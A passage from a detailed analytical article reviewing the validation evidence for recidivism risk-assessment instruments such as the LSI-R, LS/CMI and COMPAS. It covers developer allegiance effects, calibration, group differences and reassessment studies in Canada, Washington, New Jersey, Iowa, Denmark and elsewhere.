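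MHS also reports in the post that in a study of 136 Canadians under community supervision, reassessment was associated with a lower risk of reoffending. It concludes that reassessment is a good opportunity to improve the management of risk. But someone who reoffends in the second month may never reach a reassessment in the twelfth. Unless researchers start counting at the date of reassessment, the reassessed group will exclude the quickest reoffenders and look safer even if reassessment had no effect.

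Northpointe followed 6,485 Californians after their release from prison and found that each needs scale was associated with return to prison for a technical violation (a breach of parole conditions). The association was strongest for vocational and educational problems. Each extra decile on that scale went with an 11% higher rate of return, so the rate in decile 10 was about two and a half times that in decile 1. For social isolation, which had the weakest association, it was about 1.4 times. Northpointe calls the effects "fairly modest in size" but concludes that the scales are useful measures of what treatment might target. People with more problems went back to prison sooner, but the figures come from one assessment per person, so they can't show whether someone whose needs score later fell was any less likely to return.

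## Three decades of Level of Service studies and who carried them out

MHS can cite far more research than Northpointe can. Researchers have tested the Level of Service instruments since the 1980s, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results. The pooled accuracy is respectable, but it varies with who ran the studies and in which country. These two influences are hard to separate because the developers are Canadian and the studies they were involved in overlap heavily with the Canadian ones.

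### The 2014 meta-analysis

The most comprehensive meta-analysis is *Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales*, published in 2014 by Olver, Stockdale and Wormith. They combined 128 studies, covering 151 separate samples and 137,931 people, and counted as recidivism whatever recorded event each study had used. The average correlation (r) between score and recidivism was about 0.3 for recidivism of any kind and a little over 0.2 for violent recidivism.

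The instruments' average r is lower for violence, but r falls when the outcome is rarer, so they may rank people equally well for both outcomes.

Olver and colleagues found that scores predicted recidivism among men and women, and among ethnic minorities and other people. That is fairly easy to show in a pool of this size, and scores can rank people correctly within two groups even if the same score corresponds to a different reoffending rate in each.

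In its 2026 post *Implementing LS/CMI Across Global Contexts*, MHS says that the Canadian studies in the meta-analysis showed the strongest prediction and the American ones "slightly smaller" effects. It gives no figures for the difference.

One of the three authors, Wormith, has a financial interest in the result because he wrote the LS/CMI with Andrews and Bonta, the developers of the original inventory, and receives royalties on sales. Olver and Stockdale did not write any of the instruments. Pooling follows fixed formulas, so a developer has less room to influence the result than in a single validation study. But the average includes the developers' own studies, along with any bias in them.

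### What developers find and what others find

The allegiance effect is the tendency of an instrument's developers to report higher accuracy than other researchers do. It can arise without dishonesty, since a developer may leave a disappointing study unpublished or believe in good faith that poor training caused a poor result.

In *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008) tested for this effect with three other instruments: the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99, also for sexual offenders. The average r was 0.37 in studies by the instruments' authors and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The gap remained when they left out the initial validation studies. No other feature of the studies or samples that they examined made a significant difference.

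The Level of Service developers then examined their own instruments in *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* (Andrews, Bonta and colleagues, 2011). They found that accuracy rose with longer follow-up and with the investigators' allegiance to the instruments. When they combined the two influences, the average r rose from the 0.20s through the mid-0.30s to the 0.40s for both men and women. According to an author's note, Bonta, Wormith and the estate of Andrews receive royalties.

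The table converts these correlations into approximate AUCs, assuming that 30% of people reoffend and that scores follow a bell curve among both those who reoffend and those who don't. For the ranges in the 2011 analysis, it uses correlations of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45.

| Studies | r | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Level of Service, lowest group in the 2011 analysis | 0.20s | 0.65 |
| Level of Service, middle group | mid-0.30s | 0.72 |
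| Level of Service, highest group | 0.40s | 0.78 |
| Three other instruments, independent researchers | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Three other instruments, their authors | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The table exaggerates the spread in the 2011 analysis, because longer follow-ups bring base rates closer to 50%, which raises r even if the instrument predicts no better. If 20% reoffended in the short follow-ups and 50% in the long ones, the AUCs would run from about 0.68 to 0.76. That is still a large difference for one family of instruments. An agency that expects 0.76 and gets 0.68 will make noticeably more mistakes than it planned for.

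When Andrews and colleagues controlled for whether a study was Canadian, the effects of allegiance and follow-up were no longer statistically significant. The instruments may work best in Canada, whoever tests them, or developers' studies and Canadian studies may overlap so much that a statistical model can't separate their effects. Neither explanation fits well with MHS's "slightly smaller", because the gap between Canada and other countries is probably substantial if nationality can account for so much of the difference between developers' results and everyone else's.

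### The 2013 review and the LSI-R

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) ran a larger test in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* They gathered results for nine widely used instruments from 83 studies, with 104 samples and 30,165 people. Of those people, 31% offended over an average of four and a half years. Developers of the instrument tested were among the authors for 12 of the samples.

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that an instrument flags a reoffender divided by the odds that it flags a non-reoffender. They counted a moderate or high score as a flag. An instrument that flags half of the reoffenders (odds of 1 to 1) and a quarter of everyone else (odds of 1 to 3) has a ratio of 3. Independent studies averaged 3.08, and developers' studies averaged 6.22. At 6.22, an instrument that flags the same quarter of non-reoffenders would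 flag about two-thirds of the reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 300 reoffend, it would correctly flag about 50 more people than an instrument with a ratio of 3, with no more wrong flags.

The review found an allegiance effect among other instruments. The LSI-R was one of the nine it covered, but its developers had worked on none of its 11 samples, so the review can't show whether the Level of Service developers also report better results than other people do.

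That imbalance also weakens the main finding. Three of the nine instruments, including the LSI-R, had no samples from their developers, yet these three supplied 37 of the 92 independent samples. Part of the gap between 6.22 and 3.08 could therefore come from differences between the instruments. Singh and colleagues could not compare developers with outsiders for each instrument, because no instrument had more than three studies by its developers.

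Two further checks make the size of the effect uncertain. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for each sample's offence type, ethnic mix and average age, the estimated effect stayed large but fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). When they counted only high scores as flags, grouping moderate scores with low ones, they found no clear effect (p = 0.31).

Developers of other instruments had already disputed the idea. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who developed two of the three instruments in Blair's study, repeated the comparison after adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples. They found similar AUCs in their own studies and in independent ones. Guy reached the same conclusion in a master's thesis supervised by developers of another group of instruments. Singh and colleagues fairly object that neither ran a proper significance test, but adding unpublished studies improved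 on Blair's method.

The finding about disclosure is much firmer. In 25 studies, an author had also developed or translated the instrument, and none of those studies disclosed this to readers as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals that published studies in the review asked authors for such disclosures. Journals may have received some and chosen not to print them.

### Independent results for the LSI-R

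*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest picture of what researchers who did not develop the tools find. The team searched for validation studies of 11 instruments that courts use at sentencing and found 36, with 597,665 people in total. Their main results include only studies that had more than 500 people and no developer among the authors.

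Sixteen studies met that standard, and six of them, including those in Washington State, New Jersey and Iowa, tested the LSI-R. Together they followed 38,873 people, in five samples from the United States and one from Australia. Outcomes ranged from rearrest to reimprisonment, and follow-up lasted from one year to almost four. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, with a median of 0.65 and a pooled value of 0.64.

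That pooled value is close to the value for the lowest group in the developers' 2011 analysis. The other instruments did about as well. The pooled values were 0.66 for the Static-99, 0.62 for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, and 0.73 for the federal probation service's Post Conviction Risk Assessment, though the last came from only two studies. One study each of COMPAS and the LS/CMI met the standard, too few to pool.

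The largest LS/CMI study in the review, from Ontario, was not independent because Wormith was its lead author. The only independent LS/CMI study with more than 500 people covered 569 Australian men. MHS now recommends the LS/CMI over its predecessor, the LSI-R, but at the time of the review the LS/CMI had much less large-scale independent evidence behind it.

Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed measured calibration, and both concerned the Static-99. One found that the instrument predicted 1.9 times as many sexual reoffenders as there were, and the other 1.3 times as many. None of the Level of Service studies in the review tested whether the expected reoffending rates were right. A judge reading an LSI-R band therefore has reasonable evidence that people in higher bands reoffend more often, but hardly any about how often people in each band reoffend.

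Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, although they concede that their checklist, designed for medicine, may be too strict for use in criminology. Researchers in the American studies could often search only one state's records, so anyone who reoffended in another state was counted as not having reoffended.

The reviewers also have an allegiance. Fazel led the team that built OxRec, a rival instrument for people leaving prison, which the 2022 review presents as a better-quality tool with an AUC of 0.76. That figure comes from a paper by OxRec's development team, including Fazel, so by the standard the review applies to everyone else, it is a developers' result. This doesn't affect the LSI-R figures, which come from other people's studies.

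An earlier review had found similar gaps in the American evidence. *Performance of Recidivism Risk Assessment Instruments in U.S. Correctional Settings* (2016), by Desmarais, Johnson and Singh, covered 53 American studies of 19 instruments, published up to 2012. Most of the instruments had been tested in only one or two studies, and none stood out as the most accurate. Only two of the 53 studies reported how well raters agreed.

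### Careful use or bias

Andrews and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for the allegiance effect. People committed to an instrument are likely to make sure that staff score it reliably, that the agency supports risk assessment and that the recidivism data are accurate, all of which would raise its predictive accuracy. They liken the effect to the difference between demonstration projects and everyday programmes in research on offender treatment.

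If they are right, better assessors should produce more accurate scores even when no developer is involved. Botha, Davies and Nichols (2026) found some evidence for this in *Psychometric Properties of the LS/CMI Among Men Under Correctional Supervision in New Zealand*. Psychologists' scores predicted recidivism significantly better than scores from group programme staff, who generally have fewer qualifications and less experience of risk assessment. Both sets of scores came from the same corrections department, so nationality can't explain the difference. But the psychologists may have assessed a mix of men who were easier to rank, which would also raise their AUC.

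Rater training and agreement between raters should also account for at least part of the gap between developers' studies and other studies. Singh and colleagues found that neither factor explained any of it, but their test was weak. Rater training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples, and agreement was acceptable in all 56 samples with data on it, which left little variation to analyse.

The size of the gap is a more serious problem for the developers. Random disagreement between raters lowers a correlation to the r for error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Most estimates of reliability in the 2022 review were between 0.70 and 0.90. If developers' raters reached 0.90 and ordinary staff 0.70, an r of 0.40 at the developers' sites would fall to about 0.35 elsewhere. For it to fall to 0.25, ordinary staff's reliability would have to be about 0.35, far below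 that range.

Careful use could improve scores in other ways, for instance if interviewers check a person's answers against police records. Two interviewers who both skip that step may still agree perfectly. So the calculation doesn't rule out careful use as the explanation, but it does mean that better agreement between raters can't be the main reason.

Better recidivism records could help to explain the Canadian advantage, since some American studies miss crimes in other states. But missing records lower the AUC only modestly. For example, if an instrument has a true AUC of 0.72 in a group where 30% reoffend, and the records miss half of the reoffenders regardless of their scores, those people are counted as non-reoffenders and the AUC falls to about 0.68. If the records miss one in five, it falls only to 0.70.

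To distinguish the effect of careful use from bias, researchers would need different people to run the instrument and analyse the results. Developers could train and supervise staff at randomly chosen sites, while other sites use the vendor's normal training. An outside team would publish its analysis plan in advance and follow up everyone through the same records. If the developers' sites did better, careful use would be a real cause. If the developers' advantage appeared only when they also did the analysis, bias would be more likely. Outsiders could also re-analyse the data from the developers' existing studies, which would be a cheaper but partial test.

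The Canadian question requires comparing independent studies in Canada with developers' studies elsewhere. Without enough of both, no statistical adjustment can show whether the instruments predict less well outside Canada or whether independent researchers report weaker results.

For an agency choosing an instrument, the dispute matters less than it seems, because even if developers get better results by taking more care at their sites, an agency with ordinary staff and training will still get ordinary results. Papalia, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, describe this as the difference between how well instruments can perform when highly trained researchers do the scoring and how well they perform in a working corrections system.

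### New Zealand, Quebec and Australia

Most recent work outside the United States is by people with no stake in the instruments. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* attributes the uneven performance of tools in new jurisdictions to differences in population, policy and implementation. All three vary more between countries than between American states.

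In New Zealand, Botha and colleagues followed 772 men for one year. They describe the LS/CMI's ability to distinguish reoffenders from others as low to moderate. Its scores still added significantly to predictions of both general and violent recidivism from a static risk measure the corrections department already used. This matters for the third-generation design because a department that already holds criminal records needs a reason to spend staff time on interviews.

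Accuracy did not differ significantly between Māori and New Zealanders of European descent, and neither did the rates of general recidivism in each risk category. MHS cites the accuracy result as evidence that the LS/CMI can work broadly comparably across groups. But with 772 men, the study could have missed a fairly large gap in accuracy. If each group had 350 men and 30% of them reoffended, the AUCs would have to differ by about 0.09 to reach significance, so a difference between 0.68 and 0.62 would usually go undetected.

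MHS also reports on a French-language version of the LS/CMI in Quebec, which kept every risk/need item and the original scoring. It says the research found strong reliability and acceptable predictive validity. The study it cites, by Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), compares Indigenous and non-Indigenous men and checks whether individual items work differently in the two groups. MHS doesn't report the results of either analysis, though they are the part of the study most useful to a buyer with a mixed population.

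The French study that MHS cites tested 128 people to see whether raters agreed, whether the items were consistent with one another and whether the scores matched those of related measures. These are useful checks on a translation, but the study didn't follow anyone up to see whether they reoffended. The same post presents Scotland as a model of national adoption, with shared software, training and quality control, but it gives no recidivism results there either. Wide and orderly use may well improve scoring, as the developers say careful use does, but only a follow-up study can show that it has.

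Papalia and colleagues studied women imprisoned for serious violence in Victoria, Australia. They found that the LS/RNR (Level of Service/Risk, Need, Responsivity), a close relative of the LS/CMI, was related to every recidivism outcome they measured. The sample was small and the women's scores fell within a narrow range, which makes accuracy hard to estimate. Staff had also assessed the women at different times before release, and the researchers could not account for the effects of treatment between assessment and release.

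MHS's list of supporting research includes another Australian paper, by Coulter and Lloyd (2024), although its title favours a competitor. They report that the DRAOR, an instrument designed for repeated scoring during supervision, "improves on" the LS/RNR's prediction of short-term recidivism. This matters for MHS's claims about reassessment, because a tool that staff can update quickly may track changes in someone's life better than a long inventory repeated once a year.

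### Denmark

The Danish prison service introduced the LS/RNR in 2015 to screen new prisoners and plan their sentences. A social worker interviews each prisoner about criminal history, education, substance use, family and other matters, then rates their risk and writes a plan. In *High- or low-risk prisoner, high- or low-risk ex-offender?*, Larsen, Larsen and Berger (2025) followed the first 4,075 people assessed and then released between 2015 and 2017, and checked whether they reoffended within two years. TrygFonden, a Danish foundation, paid for the research, and the prison service collaborated on it.

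For the group as a whole, the LS/RNR was a medium-strong predictor of reoffending and could distinguish people at high, medium and low risk. But Larsen and colleagues found large differences in reoffending by age and background among people with the same risk rating. The instrument understated the risk of prisoners under 26, and of immigrants from Arab countries and their descendants. Earlier European studies had suggested that it predicted slightly less well for the same two groups.

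A validation that reported only the overall AUC would not have shown this, because a tool can rank people well even if a "medium" rating corresponds to a much higher reoffending rate at age 22 than at age 50.

The scoring rules may explain the age result. The Level of Service inventories don't include a person's current age as an item, whereas COMPAS subtracts points for every year of age. Young people reoffend more than older people, but they have had less time to accumulate the convictions that add points for criminal history. Two men with the same total may therefore pose quite different risks if one reached it in three years and the other in thirty.

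The result for Arab minorities is harder to interpret. Larsen and colleagues suggest that interviewers may have misjudged some prisoners, or that prisoners understood the questions differently, but they could not test either idea. They found that some items, such as family circumstances and alcohol or drug problems, seemed to matter less for the two groups. The police may also watch some groups more closely and so record more of their offences. If so, part of the apparent understatement would come from the outcome data rather than the score.

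Danish prisons use the scores to decide which programmes each prisoner gets, so the likely harm is that young and Arab-background prisoners are offered too little help, or the wrong kind. Larsen and colleagues could not check whether that had happened. They recommend caution in using the instrument further, and suggest more training for the staff who score it and regular tests of whether their scores agree.

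## Washington State and New Jersey: the LSI-R tested on released prisoners

Washington State adopted the LSI-R in 1999, replaced it in 2008 with a tool that used only criminal records, and returned to interviews in 2017 with its own instrument. Researchers measured accuracy on Washington cases before each replacement, so their results help show how much interviews improve on predictions from criminal records alone. In New Jersey, researchers mostly tested whether the LSI-R works equally well for different groups.

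### Washington's test of the LSI-R

Washington's 1999 Offender Accountability Act required the corrections department to classify people convicted of felonies by their risk of reoffending and the harm they had done, and to spend more on supervising those at higher risk. Until then the department had relied on staff judgement. The legislature also told its own research institute, WSIPP, to evaluate the law, so the people who tested the LSI-R had no stake in it.

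WSIPP's 2003 study followed 22,533 people who entered the community between January 1999 and June 2000 and had an LSI-R score from within 90 days of entering. Of these, 4,426 had prison sentences and 18,107 had community supervision sentences, so the results mostly describe people who had not just left prison. WSIPP counted offences over two years and allowed a third year for the courts to process them.

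| New offence within two years | r | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Any misdemeanour or felony | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Any felony | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Violent felony | 0.12 | 0.64 |

About 26% of the group committed a new felony and 7% a violent one, which is why r is lower for violence. WSIPP also gives 0.66 for violent felonies elsewhere in the study. These values are close to the pooled 0.64 from independent studies of the LSI-R, even though the department's staff had just started using it and WSIPP warned that their early scores might be less accurate than later ones.

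Each additional LSI-R point was associated with a felony reoffending rate about 1.1 percentage points higher, and the rate did not jump at any particular score. The boundaries between MHS's risk bands are therefore conventions, at least in Washington.

WSIPP also roughly checked the LSI-R's calibration, which few studies do. MHS had published the share of 956 Canadian male prisoners in each score band who were back in jail or prison within a year. WSIPP calculated the same shares for 3,797 men released from Washington's prisons.

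| LSI-R band | Canadian men returned | Washington men returned |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 18% |
| Low/moderate | 31% | 33% |
| Moderate | 48% | 48% |
| Moderate/high | 57% | 60% |
| High | 76% | 67% |

The rates match well in the middle bands, where most of the men were. For women, MHS had published only the distribution of scores, and Washington's was very different, with 8% of women in the low band compared with 51% of the Canadian women.

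Within Washington, people with similar LSI-R scores also reoffended at different rates. Among those in the fifth decile of scores, 29% of men and 18% of women committed a new felony. The figures were 36% for people with prison sentences and 24% for those on community supervision. WSIPP also found a gap of about 10 percentage points between white and non-white people.

Most of the LSI-R's accuracy came from its ten criminal history items. On their own, they had an AUC of 0.67 for felonies, slightly better than the 0.66 for all 54 items. The education/employment and companions items each had an AUC of 0.62, the financial items 0.54, and the emotional/personal items 0.51, which is practically no better than chance.

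When WSIPP entered all 54 items into one regression, 28 had a significant link with new felonies, but eight of those were linked to lower odds even though the LSI-R counts them as raising risk. Reliance on social assistance, for example, adds a point to a person's LSI-R total, but in Washington it was associated with about 20% lower odds of a new felony after accounting for the other items. Violent felonies were linked to a different set of items. A record of assault was the only criminal history item without a significant link to felonies in general, yet it was associated with more than double the odds of a violent one.

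WSIPP then added facts from official records to the LSI-R total, including age, sex and counts of past convictions by type, and wrote separate equations for felonies and violent felonies. The AUC rose to 0.77 for both. That figure is slightly too high because WSIPP tested the equations on the same people whose data it had used to set the weights. WSIPP recommended keeping the LSI-R and adding the records data, but the department asked for a tool that used records alone.

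### A tool built from criminal records

The new instrument, which WSIPP described in 2007, has 26 items covering age, sex, juvenile record, adult convictions by type, and violations of sentence or supervision. It does not require an interview. Each item is weighted separately in three scores, one for any felony, one for property or violent felonies, and one for violent felonies. For example, a felony conviction for domestic violence adds 3 points to the felony score but 10 to the violent score.

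WSIPP set the weights on 308,423 cases from 1986 to early 2000 and tested them on 51,648 cases from 2001 and 2002. The outcome was a new felony conviction in a Washington court for an offence committed within three years. The AUCs in the later group were 0.742 for any felony, 0.733 for property or violent felonies and 0.732 for violent felonies. These were only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than in the earlier group.

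WSIPP concluded that the new tool, which it had developed, was more accurate than the LSI-R. But its evidence was the AUCs from 2003, which came from different people and a shorter follow-up. WSIPP had also changed its labels. In 2003 it called an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70 "moderate" and anything higher "strong", while in 2007 it called the 0.60s "weak" and the 0.70s "moderate". The LSI-R in 2003 and the new tool in 2007 were therefore both labeled "moderate", although the new tool ranks higher on either scale.

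The records-only tool fixed one of the LSI-R's problems. Within each risk level, people with prison sentences and people on community supervision now reoffended at similar rates (14% and 16% at the low level, for example). It still overstated the risk of violence for women. Its felony AUCs fell in a narrow range, from 0.716 for Native Americans to 0.748 for Asian Americans, but it predicted property and violent felonies noticeably less well for African Americans (0.691) and Asian Americans (0.678) than for the whole group.

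The department began using the records-only tool in 2008, with a separate needs assessment for referring people to programmes. A year later the legislature required the department to use whichever instrument the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) recommended as the most accurate. So when the department commissioned another instrument, the STRONG-R, from Zachary Hamilton of Washington State University, WSIPP (2014) compared five instruments that researchers had tested in the state.

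The last column of the table below converts the AUCs into numbers of people. It assumes that 300 of 1,000 people reoffend, that scores follow a bell curve, and that each tool's cut-off wrongly flags a quarter of the 700 who do not reoffend.

| Instrument | Test group | AUC | Reoffenders flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | 22,533 | 0.660 | 139 |
| Records-only tool, 2007 test | 51,648 | 0.742 | 179 |
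| Records-only tool, newer cases | 35,788 | 0.689 | 153 |
| Records-only tool, revised version | 35,788 | 0.660 | 139 |
| Washington version of Ohio's tool | 35,788 | 0.660 | 139 |
| STRONG-R | 35,788 | 0.720 | 168 |

The records-only tool lost about two-thirds of its lead over the LSI-R when researchers tested it on people from roughly eight years later, and the revised version had no lead. The LSI-R might also have become less accurate, but nobody tested it on the newer cases. For this reason, the institute advised periodically re-weighting and retesting any instrument.

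It recommended the STRONG-R, whose 0.720 came from a working paper by the tool's developers. One of them was Robert Barnoski, who had co-written both of the institute's earlier studies.

### What Washington uses now

The STRONG-R is now called the Washington ONE. *Overview of the Washington ONE Risk Assessment Tool* (Bagdon-Cox and Adams, 2023) describes four weighted models for each sex, covering any felony, violence, property and drugs. Together, the models place a person in one of six risk levels. The tool scores needs separately, in eight areas.

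Under the Washington State Department of Corrections' current policy, *Risk and Needs Assessment Process* (2026), a case manager interviews each person face to face and reassesses them later to measure change. But a reassessment can change a person's official risk level only when it follows an update to their criminal record. Someone who finds steady work and stops using drugs may get a new case plan, but their official risk level stays the same.

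This rule began as a temporary measure while the department studied the new scores. By 2022 the official level differed from the latest assessment for 12.8% of people under supervision in the community and 17.4% of prisoners. Washington therefore interviews people to score the dynamic items, but mostly doesn't let those items change the level once it is set.

Before closing a case, the department also reviews any low or moderate rating that decides whether the person gets supervision. Staff did 715 of these reviews in 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Case Management Services* (2026). Reviewing only the lower ratings will catch people whom staff scored too low, but not those wrongly scored as high risk. Hamilton, now at the University of Nebraska, is evaluating the instrument again to check that it is still the most accurate available.

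### What the interview adds

The LSI-R's interview added very little to prediction in Washington, partly because of how the LSI-R is scored. Education and companions were still linked to new felonies after WSIPP accounted for criminal history, but the total score is a simple sum, so items with no predictive value count just as much and dilute the useful ones. In the 2003 regression that combined the LSI-R with official records, a score ten points higher was still associated with about a third higher odds of a new felony, though part of that could come from the LSI-R's own criminal history items.

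The STRONG-R, which weights its items, outperformed the records-only tool by 0.03 on the same people. The improvement may come from the interview or from fitting the weights to more recent cases. Refitting the records-only items to those cases would show which explanation is right. Researchers in California found something similar when they compared COMPAS with simple records.

With an AUC gain of 0.03, an agency would correctly flag about 15 more reoffenders in the group of 1,000. If each interview takes 45 minutes, interviewing the whole group would take 750 hours of staff time, or about 50 hours for each additional reoffender flagged. That is a poor use of staff time if prediction is the only purpose.

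The usual reply is that interviews are for planning treatment, which a list of convictions can't guide. The Washington department evidently agreed, since it kept a needs assessment alongside the records-only tool and then asked for an instrument that would match people to programmes and track how they changed.

This is a good reason to interview people, but it isn't evidence for the vendors' accuracy claims. To support the reason itself, researchers would have to show that the interviews identify problems correctly and that people who get matching help reoffend less, and an AUC measures neither. This reason also doesn't justify including every need in the risk score. A person with emotional problems may well deserve help, but in Washington such problems had no link to new felonies. Each one still added a point to the total that helped determine how closely officers watched the person. The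 Washington ONE's designers argue for scoring needs separately, using only items that can change and that predict recidivism.

### New Jersey: the dispute over ethnic groups

Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues (2008), in *The LSI-R and the Compas*, tested both instruments on 975 men released from New Jersey prisons between 1999 and 2002. They compared scores already in the men's files with what happened in the 12 months after release. Three of the researchers worked at universities and the fourth at Community Education Centers, a private company, so neither vendor employed them.

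They concluded that the LSI-R total score and the COMPAS recidivism score both had "inconsistent validity" across ethnic groups, and that different problems predicted reoffending in different groups. The LSI-R was significantly more likely to wrongly classify African American men as future reoffenders than white or Hispanic men.

Northpointe objected that only 276 men had COMPAS outcome data and that only one of the white men had reoffended. The objection is decisive for white men, because with one reoffender the AUC is the share of the other white men who scored lower than he did. If a different man had reoffended, the AUC could have been almost any value.

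The objection is weaker for the other groups. Suppose 200 of the 276 were African American and 40 of those reoffended. An AUC of 0.65 would then have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful score from a nearly useless one, but not to distinguish 0.65 from the 0.70 that Northpointe advertises.

Schlager and Simourd (2007) found that LSI-R total scores correlated at only 0.06 with rearrest and 0.09 with reconviction among African American and Hispanic men.

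A much larger New Jersey study, *The Validity of the Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, followed 9,454 people for a year after prison. The LSI-R was a valid predictor for different combinations of race and sex, but it was poor at separating people who reoffended from those who did not. In a sample that large, even a weak predictor can count as valid. On this evidence, the LSI-R's main problem in New Jersey was that it predicted weakly for everyone, and the uneven results in Fass's smaller groups may be partly due to chance.

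### New Jersey: women and men on parole

The New Jersey study that MHS cites in its blog post looked at differences by sex rather than ethnicity. The sample included all 450 women whom the parole board chose to release in 2006 and who had both an LSI-R score and recidivism data, plus 450 men selected at random from the same pool. Within three years, 66% of the men and 50% of the women were rearrested.

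The AUCs for rearrest, reconviction and technical parole violations ranged from 0.615 (reconviction among women) to 0.646 (rearrest among men). The instrument was not very accurate, but it was about equally accurate for women and men, which gives some support to MHS's view that one general instrument can serve both.

A cut-off of 23 points flagged 61% of the people who were later rearrested and 42% of those who weren't. Because 58% of the whole group were rearrested, this works out to about 67% of the people above the cut-off and 48% of those below it. Rearrest rates also didn't always rise from one risk band to the next. Among men, 76% of the moderate band were rearrested, compared with 69% of the moderate/high band above it.

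The researchers blamed the way New Jersey used the LSI-R. A contractor scored prisoners before their parole hearings. After release, the form stayed in a paper file, and the parole officers' database held only the total score. Officers were supposed to have a new score every six months, but of 15,918 people under supervision, 6,546 had an older score and 1,455 had none.

This is a fair criticism of the parole system, but it doesn't explain the weak AUCs. The study tested the scores from before release, so missing or outdated later scores didn't affect the result. The AUCs wouldn't have been higher if officers had read the forms. If officers had used the scores to send high-risk parolees to effective programmes, fewer high scorers would have reoffended, and the AUC would have gone down. The contractor may have scored people carelessly, which would lower accuracy, but the study didn't test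 that.

The parole board is a likelier cause. Its members saw the LSI-R results before deciding whom to release, and the study covered only people they released. None of the 900 scored in the high band. About 3% of the men leaving Washington's prisons did, and at that rate the New Jersey sample would have included about a dozen such men. The board presumably also had good reasons for releasing the higher scorers it did let out, such as a solid plan for housing and work, and those people would then reoffend less than their scores implied. Both effects lower the AUC. The LSI-R would probably have done better on everyone in New Jersey's prisons, but parole officers supervise only the people the board releases.

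## Iowa: whether a second LSI-R score predicts better than the first

Most of the evidence for scoring people again on the LSI-R comes from Iowa, including the study behind MHS's claim that lower totals "resulted in" less reoffending. Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2007), in *The Predictive Validity of the LSI-R on a Sample of Offenders*, followed 902 people on probation and 243 on parole there for about two years after an initial assessment in 2003. A third had a new arrest for a felony or an indictable misdemeanour. The single score was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.64 for probationers and 0.65 for parolees, about the same as the pooled value from independent LSI-R studies elsewhere. A second interview is justified as a way to predict reoffending only if it does noticeably better than that.

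### What "reassessment works" can mean

Each of the three claims about reassessment needs its own test, and a study can support one without supporting the others.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The later score predicts better than the earlier one | Compare the two AUCs for the same people, counting only offences committed after the later score |
| The change between the scores carries extra information | Check whether the earlier score improves a forecast that already uses the later one |
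| Lowering a person's score prevents reoffending | Randomly assign a programme that lowers scores, then compare reoffending |

Researchers often test for change in a weaker way. They put the first score and the change into one regression and look for a significant effect of the change:

log-odds of reoffending = a + b × first score + c × (later score − first score)

The same equation can be rearranged as:

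log-odds of reoffending = a + (b − c) × first score + c × later score

The coefficient c is the weight on the later score. A significant c means that the later score adds information to the first, as a newer measurement should. Whether the change matters in its own right depends on b − c, the weight on the first score. If b and c are equal, the first score drops out, and a man who went from 35 to 25 has the same forecast as a man who scored 25 both times. If b is larger, the man who improved is still the higher risk, and an agency should keep his old score on file.

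### The Iowa results

In *Predictive Validity and the Impact of Change in Total LSI-R Score*, Vose, Smith and Cullen (2013) studied 2,849 people on probation or parole in Iowa who had at least two LSI-R scores between August 2000 and September 2005. The LSI-R was a valid predictor of recidivism at both assessments, and a change in the total score was associated with a change in the risk of reoffending. Validity at both assessments doesn't show that the second score predicted better than the first. An instrument with an AUC of 0.65 each time would be valid at both, but its second score would rank people no more accurately than its first.

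The Iowa Department of Corrections had already told its staff in *LSI-R Scores* (2009) that a reduction in the score over time "results in a lower risk" of reoffending. In a second bulletin that year, the department reported that a 10% drop in the score was associated with a 6% reduction in recidivism among the highest-risk people. Among the lowest-risk people, whose recidivism rate was already low, a lower score made little difference. The department found that a change in the score also mattered for women and for African Americans.

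Those figures are close to what single scores would predict. Lowenkamp and Bechtel's regression compared different people scored once each, and the odds of a new arrest were about 6% higher for each additional LSI-R point. By that estimate, someone with a score of 40 had roughly a 55% chance of a new arrest. A 10% drop, to 36, lowers the chance to about 49%. For someone with a score of 10, a 10% drop is one point and lowers the chance from about 17% to 16%.

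If the department's 6% means percentage points, people whose scores fell to 36 reoffended about as often as people who started at 36. That would give some support to replacing old scores with new ones. It would also suggest that b and c are about equal, so that the latest score already includes any predictive information in the drop.

Part of the contrast between high-risk and low-risk people also comes from measuring change in percentages. A 10% change is four points for someone with a high first score but one point for someone with a low one.

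Labrecque, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Reassessment*, nevertheless recommend that future research look at percentage change. They found the LSI-R a valid predictor and were the first to relate changes in its separate domains to recidivism. They report that only two of the hundreds of earlier LSI-R studies had tested whether score changes were related to reoffending. One was a 2009 paper by Vose, Lowenkamp, Smith and Cullen, which apparently used the same 2,849 Iowans. The evidence on LSI-R change is therefore thinner than the number of papers suggests, and Paula Smith co-wrote three of those papers.

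The other early study was British. Raynor (2007), in *Risk and need assessment in British probation*, reviewed what probation services had learned from the LSI-R. Several services in England and Wales used it from 1996 until about 2000, and Jersey kept it. One source was *Risk and need assessment in probation services*, a Home Office evaluation that found the LSI-R broadly reliable for predicting reconviction and for measuring change in risk. Schlager and Pacheco (2011) later found that the average total score fell significantly among 179 American parolees over about six months, as did eight of the ten domain scores. They had no recidivism data, so they could not test whether these changes predicted reoffending.

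### Does the change add anything to the latest score?

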